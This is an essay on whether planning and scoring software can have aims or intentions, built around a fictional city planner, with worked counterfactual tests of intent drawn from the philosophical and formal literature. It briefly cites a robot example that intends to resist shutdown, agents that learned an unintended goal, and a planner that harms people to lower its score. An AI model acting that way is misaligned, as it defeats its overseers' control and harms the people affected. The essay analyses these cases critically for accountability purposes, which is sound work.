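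It is also hard to say what would count as the planner answering the question. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, notes that we can at least in principle discuss other people's reasons with them, but thinks this isn't feasible at all with inscrutable algorithms, such as deep-learning systems with very large numbers of factors. A planner that lists its options and their scores is easier to understand than those systems, but printing scores is still not the same as taking part in a discussion.

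Anscombe held that animals can have intentions although they have no distinct way of expressing them. A cat stalking a bird, for example, seems to intend to catch it, even though the cat can't answer questions about what it is doing. Accepting such cases makes her account more plausible, but it also makes it harder to exclude machines. Anyone who accepts that the cat has intentions but denies that the planner does needs a reason other than the planner's inability to answer questions.

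Donald Davidson thought Anscombe's knowledge condition was too strict. He imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can answer that the man still knows what he is trying to do and would press again if he found a blank sheet. On either view, an uncertain forecast wouldn't by itself prevent a planner from acting intentionally.

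Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) begins from the fact that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. They cope by settling some matters in advance. If someone intends to be in Lyon on Thursday, the intention does several jobs that a mere wish to visit Lyon does not:

- It is stable, so the person doesn't reopen the question every hour.
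- It has to be consistent with their other plans and their beliefs, which rules out a Thursday dinner in Marseille.
- It calls for means, so they start looking for a train.

A scheduling version of the city's planner could do all of these. If it decided on Monday to close a tram line on Friday, it would then reject any Friday plan that needed the tram, work out how many replacement buses to order, and reconsider the closure only if something important changed. In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack described a similar design for software agents, with a filter that screened out options incompatible with existing plans and an override for options important enough to reopen those plans. A planner that makes a new choice every hour has no such commitments.

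Bratman justifies his norms for plans largely by how they help agents with limited time and information, and a computer with limited time can benefit in the same way. This helps answer the objection that a filter doesn't amount to commitment because inconsistent plans, which make a person irrational, are just a bug in a program.

But the reply oddly implies that a computer fast enough to recompute the whole week every minute would intend less by Bratman's standard, because it would have less need for plans. It might still steer the city more effectively than before. An operator could even reduce the system's "intent" by making it recompute more often. The absence of a plan is therefore poor evidence that a system has no aim.

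Bratman's own theory leaves room for this. He describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets. If the player hits one, they do so intentionally. But they could not rationally have intended to hit each target, because they knew that those intentions could not both succeed. They were aiming at both targets without planning to hit both. The hourly planner could similarly have an aim but no plan.

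### Borrowed aims

Searle denies that the right kind of behaviour could be enough. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compares a thirsty person, a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" and a lawn that someone calls thirsty because it needs water. The person's thirst is intrinsic. The sentence's meaning derives from the people who use French. The lawn only behaves *as if* it were thirsty.

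Searle puts software with the sentence and the lawn. In his Chinese room argument, someone who knows no Chinese follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese messages in Chinese. People outside might think that the room understands them, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. On this view, the planner's disorder score is about disorder only because the city's staff read it that way, and any aim the planner has is one that people gave it.

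This gives the same verdict on all four mechanisms, though it is most convincing for fixed rules.

In an essay in *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett replies with a story about someone who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The builder can't foresee what the robot will face, so they design it to find energy, set its own subsidiary goals and deal with other robots. Searle would have to say that all the robot's goals are borrowed from the sleeper. But on Richard Dawkins's picture, evolution built human beings as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals are borrowed because of where they came from, ours should be too.

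Searle can answer that the sleeper has aims to pass on and evolution does not. Dennett agrees that evolution has no mind, but concludes from this that real aims can arise from a process that has no aims. Inspecting the city's planner would not settle their disagreement.

A trained system can learn an aim that its makers did not give it. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained software agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They could still get through the level but had not learned to pursue the coin. Their makers wanted them to reach the coin and rewarded them for it, so nobody lent them the aim of reaching the far end. Searle could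 still call it an as-if aim. But if this aim counts as "borrowed", an assessor can conclude from the word only that the system lacks a mind of its own, not that it steers where its makers wanted it to.

Ferreira makes a related distinction between the training process, which has an author, and the resulting algorithm, which doesn't. Developers sometimes say that applying an algorithm is blameless because the data shaped it. Ferreira replies that people still chose the data, the algorithm's criteria and its role, and that both the makers and their clients can be held responsible for those choices. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it doesn't depend on Searle's view of the mind. We can hold a city responsible for choosing recorded incidents as its criterion without claiming that anyone there wanted fewer witnesses.

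### Agency without a mind like ours

Several recent philosophers hold that an agent needs more than feedback but less than a human mind. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with companies and states, which many people already treat as agents. For List, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. A risk score has representations but no motivations. PredPol's forecast represents future records, but sending patrols wherever the number is highest is a minimal kind of motivation. The planner has a forecast for each option, a score it is built to lower and the power to suspend transit, so it counts as an agent by this definition.

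Luciano Floridi's conditions for agency are easier to meet in one respect, because they don't require a forecast. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and J. W. Sanders required that an agent interact with its environment, change its state without an external prompt and change the rules by which it does so. A patrol allocator that refits itself every day could meet these conditions without predicting what its patrols will do. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2025), Floridi argues that AI is better understood as a new form of agency than as a form of intelligence.

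Floridi and Sanders also make the verdict depend on the level of description. Someone watching a learning system's outputs sees its rules change, while someone reading its code sees a single learning rule that never changes. They accept this and ask people to state which level they are using. In a dispute about harm, each side could easily pick the level that suited it.

Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) is more useful for telling allocators and planners apart. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which of them lead to good results. Butlin argues that such systems plausibly meet the conditions for minimal agency. He thinks one may reasonably go further and say that systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can act for reasons.

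Psychologists draw a comparable distinction in rats. In experiments published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. If a rat then presses less, before it can learn that pressing now brings bad food, its pressing depended on what it expected to get. A rat that keeps pressing as before is acting more from habit.

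Suppose, similarly, that the city removes graffiti from the disorder score. An allocator that has only learned which patrol routes earned rewards will keep visiting the graffiti spots until new rewards retrain it, whereas a planner that computes the score of each option will stop visiting them at its next decision. PredPol's daily refit involves no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes a system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, and capacity to plan long-term and act for reasons, rather than setting a single threshold. This makes it possible to say which of these change when a city changes its procedures. If an official has to approve every closure, the planner becomes less autonomous and has less direct effect, but it is just as goal-directed as before. Chiappetta and Mahari's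 behavioural profile is similar, whereas *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* still looks for a minimum.

Someone who accepts a functional account can say that the planner aims at low records and still deny that anyone should blame it. List doesn't treat agency as sufficient for responsibility; he adds further conditions, including the ability to make moral judgements. A critic will object that functional accounts leave out what gives intention its moral weight, because the planner feels nothing, has nothing at stake and has no idea that stranding a patient is wrong. All of this may be true, but it's an objection to treating the planner as a *responsible* agent.

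### Facts, words and working standards

David Chalmers proposes a simple way of finding out how much of a dispute is about language. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011) he recommends banning the contested word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. If the press officer and the patients' group had to do without "intent" and "purpose", several disagreements might remain:

- whether the planner's forecasts contained anything about patients;
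- whether it would still have suspended transit if doing so had not lowered recorded incidents;
- whether it kept to a plan or chose afresh every hour;
- whether its goal was the one its makers specified.

These are questions of fact, and code, logs and tests can help answer all of them. Once they are answered, whether to say the planner has "purpose" or only "quasi-intentionality" is mostly a choice of words. Searle and Dennett disagree about more than words, because Searle believes there is a further fact about whether a system has intrinsic intentionality, and Dennett denies it. Logs won't resolve that dispute, and an assessor shouldn't delay a verdict on a tram closure until it is resolved.

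The choice of word still matters, because people attach blame and legal liability to "intent". If the standard is too weak, almost everything counts as having intent. *The Things We Do* introduces feedback control with a flush toilet, which keeps a certain amount of water ready for the next flush. If a toilet's cistern counts as having intent, accusing a city of intent isn't very serious. A weak standard also lets officials blame the machine by saying that it wanted the closures.

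A standard for intent can also be too strong. If intent requires consciousness or the ability to discuss one's reasons, the operator of an ordinary planner can deny intent before anyone has checked its logs. The same denial would be true of every such planner, however it chooses its actions, so we learn nothing from it about how the one that did the harm made its choice.

Suppose two cities run the same planning software and both suspend transit. In the first, the disorder score falls because station staff go home and stop recording incidents, and the missed hospital appointments don't affect it. In the second, somebody has added queues outside the hospital to the score, and the planner suspends transit because it forecasts that fewer patients will arrive. Most people would want to know which planner they were dealing with, but neither the feedback standard nor one that requires consciousness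 distinguishes them, because both planners use feedback and neither is conscious.

For software, I think the most useful working standard falls between these extremes. A system aims at an outcome if it represents that outcome as a result of its action and chooses the action because of that representation. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) similarly defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Fixed rules and risk scores fail this standard, and so does PredPol, which forecasts records but not the effects of its patrols. Planners can pass it for some outcomes and fail it for others. In the first city, the planner aims at fewer records, and the stranded patients don't figure in its choice. In the second, it aims to keep patients away from the hospital.

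An assessor who adopts this standard should say "aim" when describing the software and keep "intention" for agents that have reasons or plans in the fuller sense.

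## Testing whether a particular harm was intended

Under the working standard, a planner aims at an outcome if it chooses an action because the action leads to that outcome. This is hard to apply to a particular harm because a planner combines everything it expects from an action into a single score, and its log doesn't show which expected outcomes were reasons for the action and which were by-products. Formal tests separate the two by checking whether the planner would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

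*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed an earlier test of this kind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law instead and also counts some side effects as intended. All three papers use "intend" where a cautious assessor of software would say "aim", but their tests are easier to follow in their original wording.

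### The core test

An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. To put this in symbols, let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative and U the agent's utility. Let O be the variable in question, and o_a the value that O takes when the agent does a. The agent intended O = o_a if, for some alternative a′,

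E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, O := o_a]

The sign := means that something outside the agent's control sets O to that value, regardless of what normally causes O. For a planner that lowers a loss L instead of raising a utility, the inequality becomes L(a) ≥ L(a′, O := o_a).

Suppose the invented city expects a rally on Saturday. The planner's loss is the number of recorded incidents it predicts plus a penalty for its action, in the same units.

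| Action | Rally | Incidents | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Send stewards | Yes | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Suspend transit | No | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The planner suspends transit, and 40 patients miss treatment. To test whether it intended to stop the rally, suppose that the trains run but the organisers call the rally off. Doing nothing would then lead to 2 incidents and a loss of 2. Suspending transit would give a loss of 4, so the planner would have no reason to do it. It therefore intended to stop the rally, even though its objective function has no term for rallies. People who had planned to attend may well see stopping it as a harm in itself.

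Now suppose the same 40 patients would miss treatment even if the trains ran, because their clinic has closed. If the planner does nothing, the rally still goes ahead and the loss is still 10. The planner would still suspend transit, so it did not directly intend the missed treatments.

These calculations need a loss for situations that might never occur. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises this problem with the example of someone who bombs their own plane for the insurance money. To apply the test, an assessor may need to know how much the bomber would value a payout for a plane that never exploded, although no insurer would make one. With a planner, the assessor can overwrite one forecast and recompute the loss. But if the new combination of forecasts is unlike anything in the planner's data, the result may not mean much.

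### More than one reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that a test of one outcome at a time fails in quite ordinary cases. Their definition starts from what the agent believes, expressed as probabilities over the ways the world might work, and from how much it values each complete result. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The definition then has three steps:

1. The agent intended the action if it had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility.
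2. It intended to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set with two properties. Fixing the whole set at the values the action produces would make an alternative at least as good, and fixing only part of the set would not.
3. It intended a particular value of that variable if the value was possible under the action and no other possible value had a higher expected utility.

If the city has configured the planner so that suspending transit is its only permitted action, the first step already rules out intention.

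The second step deals with agents that have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb where two people are having lunch and who gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so by the simple test he intended neither death.

The same thing can happen in the second city from the earlier comparison, where somebody has added hospital queues to the score. Suppose that the queue adds 5 to the loss unless the patients stay away. Doing nothing then has a loss of 15 and sending stewards 12, but suspending transit still has a loss of 4. Doing nothing would have a loss of 7 if the rally were certain not to happen, or 10 if the patients were certain to miss treatment. Neither guarantee alone would make the planner leave the trains running, but both together would, because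 the loss from doing nothing would fall to 2. The planner therefore intended both to prevent the rally and to make the patients miss treatment.

In the first city, guaranteeing both outcomes also reduces the loss from doing nothing to 2. But guaranteeing "no rally" alone does the same, so the missed treatments are not part of the smallest set. The requirement to use the smallest set is called minimality. Without it, an assessor could add any side effect to a real reason and declare the whole set intended.

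Minimality can also exclude an outcome that the agent wanted. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and studying subtracts 1, for a total of 19. If she didn't study, a guaranteed job would be worth only 10, but guaranteed grades would also bring the job and so be worth 20. The grades alone therefore form the smallest set, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment can repair this. An assessor should check for this problem when a planner's score directly rewards two outcomes and one of them causes the other.

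### Choosing the comparison

The answer also depends on which alternatives the assessor includes in what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. They describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay.

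An operator could hide an aim by leaving actions out of the reference set. Suppose the city could also have closed the roads around the square, which would have stopped the rally at a cost of 3, for a loss of 5. If the operator compares the transit suspension only with the road closure, guaranteeing "no rally" changes nothing, because both actions stop it. The planner then seems to have intended only to save one unit of cost. If the reference set also includes doing nothing, the test again finds that the planner intended to stop the rally.

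Doing nothing should therefore usually be one of the alternatives, and an assessor should be suspicious if they all include the same harm. But including every available action can also mislead. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist cares equally about schools and clinics and picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If support for the 5 schools were guaranteed either way, he would switch to the other programme, so the definition implies that he intended to support only schools. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the sensible answer that he intended to support both.

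### The fault in the 2018 definition

Ward and colleagues keep most of the second step but reject the third, which looks for the best possible value. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that maximises viewing time. It gets its best possible result when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when this happens, so it doesn't intend the viewing that it chose its recommendations to produce.

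Suppose, similarly, that the city's planner has to decide on Friday and estimates a 10% chance of a storm. In a storm everyone would stay at home, and there would be no incidents whatever the planner did. Suspending transit has the lowest expected loss, at 3.8, compared with 6.4 for stewards and 9 for doing nothing. If the planner suspended transit, the square would hold an ordinary crowd on a dry day and be empty in a storm. The empty square is the better result, so the 2018 definition implies that the planner intended the empty square and not the ordinary crowd.

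Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipated this. They remarked that when results depend on chance, people often say "hopes" instead of "intends", and that it may then make sense to consider all reasonably good outcomes. Those outcomes would again include the ordinary crowd, but the planner would still count as hoping for a storm that it can't cause.

Ward and colleagues instead apply the test to outcomes in particular circumstances, which they call settings. They also compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action from the available information. In slightly simplified notation, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the values of the variables Y in the settings W if, for some alternative policy π̂,

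E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in W at its values under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. If an ordinary crowd were guaranteed on dry days, doing nothing would have an expected loss of only 1.8, which is less than 3.8. Adding the stormy days to the guarantee would be pointless because the square is empty then anyway, so minimality excludes them. The planner therefore intends to stop the rally on dry days and intends nothing about the crowd in a storm. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

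The two definitions agree when the planner's forecast has only one possible result, as in the first table. Most real forecasts include chance, and for those an assessor needs the later definition.

### The path from decision to score

Ward and colleagues also prove a result that an assessor can use before doing any arithmetic. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal model contains a path of arrows from the decision to the outcome and from the outcome to the utility. The first city's model contains these two chains:

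- suspend transit → no rally → fewer incidents → lower loss
- suspend transit → 40 missed treatments

The second chain never reaches the loss. The planner cannot have directly intended the missed treatments, whatever the numbers are.

A complete path does not prove intention. Suppose that stranded patients would gather outside the transport office and cause one more incident. The missed treatments would then affect the loss by raising it. Suspending transit would have a loss of 5 and remain the best option, while doing nothing would have a loss of 11 if the missed treatments were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any model with such a path, there are some numbers for which the agent intends the outcome, so an assessor who finds a path still has to calculate the losses.

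The path criterion also reduces the number of sets an assessor might need to check for minimality. Without it, a model with 10 variables has 1,023 such sets, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally very hard, but they expect it to be manageable when only a few outcomes affect the utility. Discarding every variable without a complete path helps bring a model closer to that case.

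### Harm as a means

The later version of the city's planner can also hold benefit payments. Its model includes household hardship because hardship helps predict who will move away. It forecasts that if the city holds payments, hardship will make 60 households leave and incidents will fall to 3. Holding payments adds nothing else to the planner's loss, so the total is 3. Suspending transit would give a loss of 4, so the planner holds the payments.

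To test whether the planner intended the hardship, suppose the payments go out but the same households suffer the same hardship anyway because a local factory has closed. They still leave and incidents still fall to 3, so doing nothing also has a loss of 3. The planner no longer has any reason to hold the payments, which shows that in the original case it intended the hardship as a means of reducing incidents. This is so even though nobody wrote hardship into the objective function and the engineers may never have thought about it.

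Payment holds lowered the score by causing hardship, whereas the missed treatments did nothing to lower it. The harms differ in this way even though the operator could truthfully say that neither appears in the objective function.

Ashton counts such cases as direct intent. On his definition of means-end intent, an agent also intends any intermediate result that its action causes and that is necessary for a result it directly intends. He cites an English case from 1960 about a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The man had still intended to corrupt a public official, which was the crime. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist being switched off to fetch coffee, and therefore intends all of these steps.

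The operator might reply that the planner intended the households to leave but not to suffer. Whether that is right depends on the variables used to model the situation. In one variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley threatens five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the person intended his death. They accept this, and they think the single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting him without killing him.

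The vendor could similarly split hardship into unpaid rent, which makes people leave, and distress, which has no further effect in the model. The planner would then have intended the unpaid rent but not the distress. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, gives this reply some support by arguing that an agent can intend one thing without intending another, even if it knows the two are equivalent. This is a reasonable account of aims, but it gives operators a reason to redraw the model after a complaint, so an assessor should use the variables the planner had when it acted. If the planner foresaw distress as virtually certain, the operator still has to answer for it under oblique intent.

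### Ashton's legal definitions

Ashton bases his definitions on existing law partly because he doesn't want AI developers to impose their own idea of intent on society. Before applying them, he asks whether a system is capable of intention at all, and he sets out ten requirements:

- There is a world with a measurable state, and the agent chooses actions that can change it.
- There are workable definitions of probability and causation, models of how actions change the world, and results that the agent's actions cause.
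- The agent predicts results with a causal model of its own, and there is also an objective model that people accept as accurate.
- The agent has plans, which can depend on circumstances, and aims.

Fixed rules and PredPol don't meet the requirements for intent because they don't predict the results of their actions. The city's planner can meet them if someone supplies an objective model for comparison. Ashton doubts that a learning system intends its results while it is still trying random actions, because it is trying them to find out what they do.

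His definition of direct intent has four conditions. The agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit the target still intended to hit it, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

Ashton lets an agent meet the fourth condition "implicitly" if, by its own estimate, some alternative was less likely to cause the result. He defends this with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. The argument works for that case, but the condition is too broad for a planner. Suspending transit was more likely than doing nothing to make patients miss treatment, so a planner that foresaw the missed treatments would count as directly intending them. By the same reasoning,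 the plane bomber directly intended the passengers' deaths, yet Ashton treats those deaths as obliquely intended. An assessor should instead require the outcome to pass Ward's test.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent believed to be virtually certain. In his companion paper, Ashton writes this with a confidence threshold C between 0 and 1. An agent that directly intends some result also obliquely intends a separate side effect if either

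P(side effect | action) > C

or

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

He doesn't set a value for C. If an assessor chose 95%, and the planner's model gave a 99% chance that the 40 patients would miss treatment, the planner obliquely intended that harm. If the model gave a 60% chance, the planner didn't obliquely intend it, even if the true chance was 99%.

The second inequality covers plans that will probably fail. Suppose the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the bomber gets what they want, the passengers are virtually certain to die. The bomber therefore obliquely intends their deaths. In the city, suppose no stewards are available and transit staff have a 70% chance of ignoring an order to stop the trains. The planner would still give the order, because its expected loss would be 9.6, compared with 10 for doing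 nothing. The patients would probably reach the hospital, but if the order did stop the rally, they would be virtually certain to miss treatment, so the planner would obliquely intend that harm too.

The result can depend on how the assessor describes the harm. If each of the 40 patients independently had a 10% chance of missing treatment, the risk to any one patient would be far below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of them would miss it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. Ashton similarly says of recklessness that an automated system that repeats a small risk often enough becomes very likely to cause some harm. An assessor should therefore say whether the harm is to a particular person or to anyone at all, and over how many decisions.

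Neither inequality includes the agent's utility. Ashton considers this a practical advantage, because a court only has to know that the agent intended some other result and, under the first inequality, doesn't have to identify that result. He also discusses an exception for agents whose purpose was to avoid the harm. A father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will seriously injure the child, does not obliquely intend the injury if his purpose is to save the child from harm.

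Ulterior intent is intent to do something later. An agent has it if it can foresee a situation in which it would act with direct or oblique intent, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Suppose a city installs a planner whose fixed policy is to hold payments before any large rally, because hardship will drive households away. If the planner can foresee such a rally, it already has ulterior intent to cause hardship, even if nobody has announced a rally and none is likely. A planner that chooses afresh every hour can still be committed in Ashton's sense, even though it has no plan in Bratman's sense, because a fixed policy determines what it will do.

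Ashton thinks commitment might be easier to prove for an algorithm with a fixed policy than for a person. Retraining the planner every night would weaken the evidence, because its policy might change before the next rally. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests measuring commitment over time with a number called the intention quotient, which should stay high for as long as the agent keeps the goal.

### When the harm is missing from the model

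All of these tests depend on what the agent believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the case of Louis, as do Ward and colleagues. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he didn't intend to do it by running over that pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. A test that ignored his beliefs would wrongly conclude that he did.

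With software, the same dependence creates a serious loophole. Suppose an update from the vendor removes hardship and household departures from the planner's model. The new version has learned from past records only that incidents fall to 3 when the city holds payments. It makes the same forecast as before and holds the same payments, and the same 60 households leave.

With the new model, however, the test no longer finds that the harm was intended. No path in the model leads from hardship to the loss, so if an assessor adds hardship as a by-product of the payment holds and guarantees that it also occurs when the planner does nothing, the loss stays at 10. The planner therefore did not directly intend the hardship. It did not obliquely intend it either, because its model gives hardship no probability. The test still shows that the planner intended to reduce incidents, but the operator would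 readily admit that.

Ashton thinks algorithms could conceivably use misjudged probabilities to avoid directly intending crimes, and he warns that a system might learn a model of the world that suits its own objectives. He considers it more likely that an algorithm would not predict the results of its actions. He also points out that a wrong estimate inside an algorithm can be observed, whereas a jury can't look inside a defendant's head. In the city, comparing the old and new versions of the system would show that somebody had removed hardship from it.

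A wrong model doesn't always rule out intent. If undercover police sell the plane bomber a fake bomb, the bomber has the same intent as if the bomb were real. Similarly, if the planner wrongly believed that payment holds would cause hardship and drive people away, it would have intended the hardship even if every household had enough savings to stay.

Some reinforcement learners are model-free, so they have no model to remove anything from, because they never forecast what their actions will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such a system can meet the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition of intention. Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that a system directly rewarded for an outcome could be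 said to want it, and that training makes the system choose actions that are more likely to produce it. But it concedes this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a system without a model doesn't know whether the outcome is possible.

Even if we accept the looser sense of belief, it doesn't help show that the city's planner intended hardship. A model-free version, rewarded for low incidents, could learn to hold payments because incidents fell afterwards, without learning why they fell. We might say it wants fewer incidents, but not that it wants hardship. A city that bought this type of system instead could therefore lose the evidence of a harmful means.

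Ashton compares the problem of missing knowledge to wilful blindness. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, and Ashton mentions the prosecution of company officers who tried to protect themselves by delegating responsibility. The comparison doesn't fit the updated planner very well, because a wilfully blind person suspects the truth and chooses not to look, whereas the planner has no representation of hardship on which to base a suspicion.

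The comparison fits the people who ordered the update much better, if they had seen the old version's forecasts. Even then, wilful blindness would count as knowledge of the hardship. That could support oblique intent, but it wouldn't show that anyone aimed at the hardship. The vendor may also have had a decent reason for the change, such as privacy rules that stopped the city from collecting data on rent arrears.

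An assessor can reduce the problem by running the test twice, first with the planner's own model and then with the best available model of the city. The first result shows what the planner aimed at. In the second model, hardship is back on the causal path, and guaranteeing it even when the planner does nothing again brings the loss down to 3. This doesn't prove that the updated planner intended the hardship, but it shows that the payment holds lowered the score by causing it. An operator who sees only the first result could wrongly conclude that the hardship was incidental.

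The two results should be reported separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent's own probabilities are sometimes the wrong ones for judging blame. Their example is a lazy doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. To judge how blameworthy he is, they use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. That seems right for blame, but using those probabilities to decide what he intended could lead us to conclude that a careless doctor knowingly harmed his patient.

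An assessor can also apply the guarantee test to the designers' choice of model. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. For the updated planner, the assessor would ask whether the vendor would still have removed hardship from the model if the old version had been certain to avoid a finding of intent.

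## Gathering evidence from a running system

A vendor can refuse to release a planner's causal model, and a large neural network may not contain a readable one. An assessor can still change the system's environment and watch what the system does. Ward and colleagues base a second definition of intention on this idea. To apply it, the assessor checks only whether the system's behaviour changes when someone guarantees an outcome, and doesn't need to know what the system believes or values.

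### Guarantee the outcome and watch the policy

The assessor first notes the policy the system follows in the ordinary world. They then fix some outcome at the value this policy produces, so that it will occur whatever the system does, and let the system choose again. If it chooses a different policy, it "behaviourally intends" the outcome. As in the earlier test, the assessor should fix only the smallest set of outcomes that makes the system change its policy.

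Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one based on the system's own model if two conditions hold. The system must choose the best policy under every change anyone might make to its world, and it must prefer its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome at the value the original policy already produces doesn't change how well that policy does. If a system that always chooses the best policy switches to the alternative once the outcome is fixed, the alternative must then be at least as good, which is what the model-based test requires. Conversely, suppose the alternative is at least as good once the outcome is fixed. If it is better, the system will switch. If the two are equally good, the system might keep the original policy, but the second condition rules that out.

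The city's payment holds violate the second condition. Say the vendor lets an assessor run the planner in a simulator without showing them the model. In the first run, the planner holds payments, and 60 households fall into hardship and leave. In the second, the simulator puts the same households into the same hardship whatever the planner does, and the planner's data include this. Holding payments and doing nothing now have equal losses, so the planner might keep holding payments only because its code lists that action first. The assessor can break the tie by adding 0.1 to the loss for every hold. The planner would still hold payments in the first run but stop in the second, which is evidence that it held them in order to cause hardship.

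Outside a simulator, no city should push households into hardship to test its planner. It can instead set up an emergency fund that pays every affected household the same day. If payment holds lowered incidents by causing hardship, they will no longer do so, and a planner with information about the fund will switch to another measure. The city should turn off transit suspensions during the trial so that the planner doesn't switch to those. A similar trial for the missed treatments would provide a free shuttle to the hospital. If the planner still suspends transit as often as before, it probably wasn't doing so to strand patients.

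The emergency fund also helps to assess the version of the planner from which the vendor removed hardship. That version would keep holding payments at first, because it still forecasts that incidents will fall. After some weeks the records would show that incidents were no longer falling, and the planner would stop once the vendor retrained it on those records. The updated planner therefore passes the behavioural test only when assessed together with its retraining, although neither the planner nor the retraining software has ever represented hardship. The trial shows that the payment holds persisted because hardship made them effective. That is more than the operator would admit, but it falls short of an aim as the working standard defines it.

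### Frozen scores and adaptive allocators

Whether to count the retraining is a central question in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

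The simplest example is a mouse choosing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75% of the time. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of either change and switches direction is choosing its direction because of where it will end up.

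Kenton and colleagues also separate ends from means. The experimenter cuts an outcome off from its effects, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in how that outcome comes about. If it does, the system seeks the outcome for its own sake. In the city, this would mean making it impossible for households to move away. A planner that sought hardship only to drive people out would then no longer respond to changes in whether payment holds cause hardship.

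A frozen risk score fails these tests. If a score flags benefit claims for a hold and the city starts sending flagged claimants a bonus instead, the score will go on flagging the same people. It gives different numbers for different claims, but the rule that produces them stays the same, and the tests require the rule to change. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room, and about most learned policies once training has ended. They add that each of these may count as an agent together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. An assessor who tests a frozen score should therefore say whether the test included its developers.

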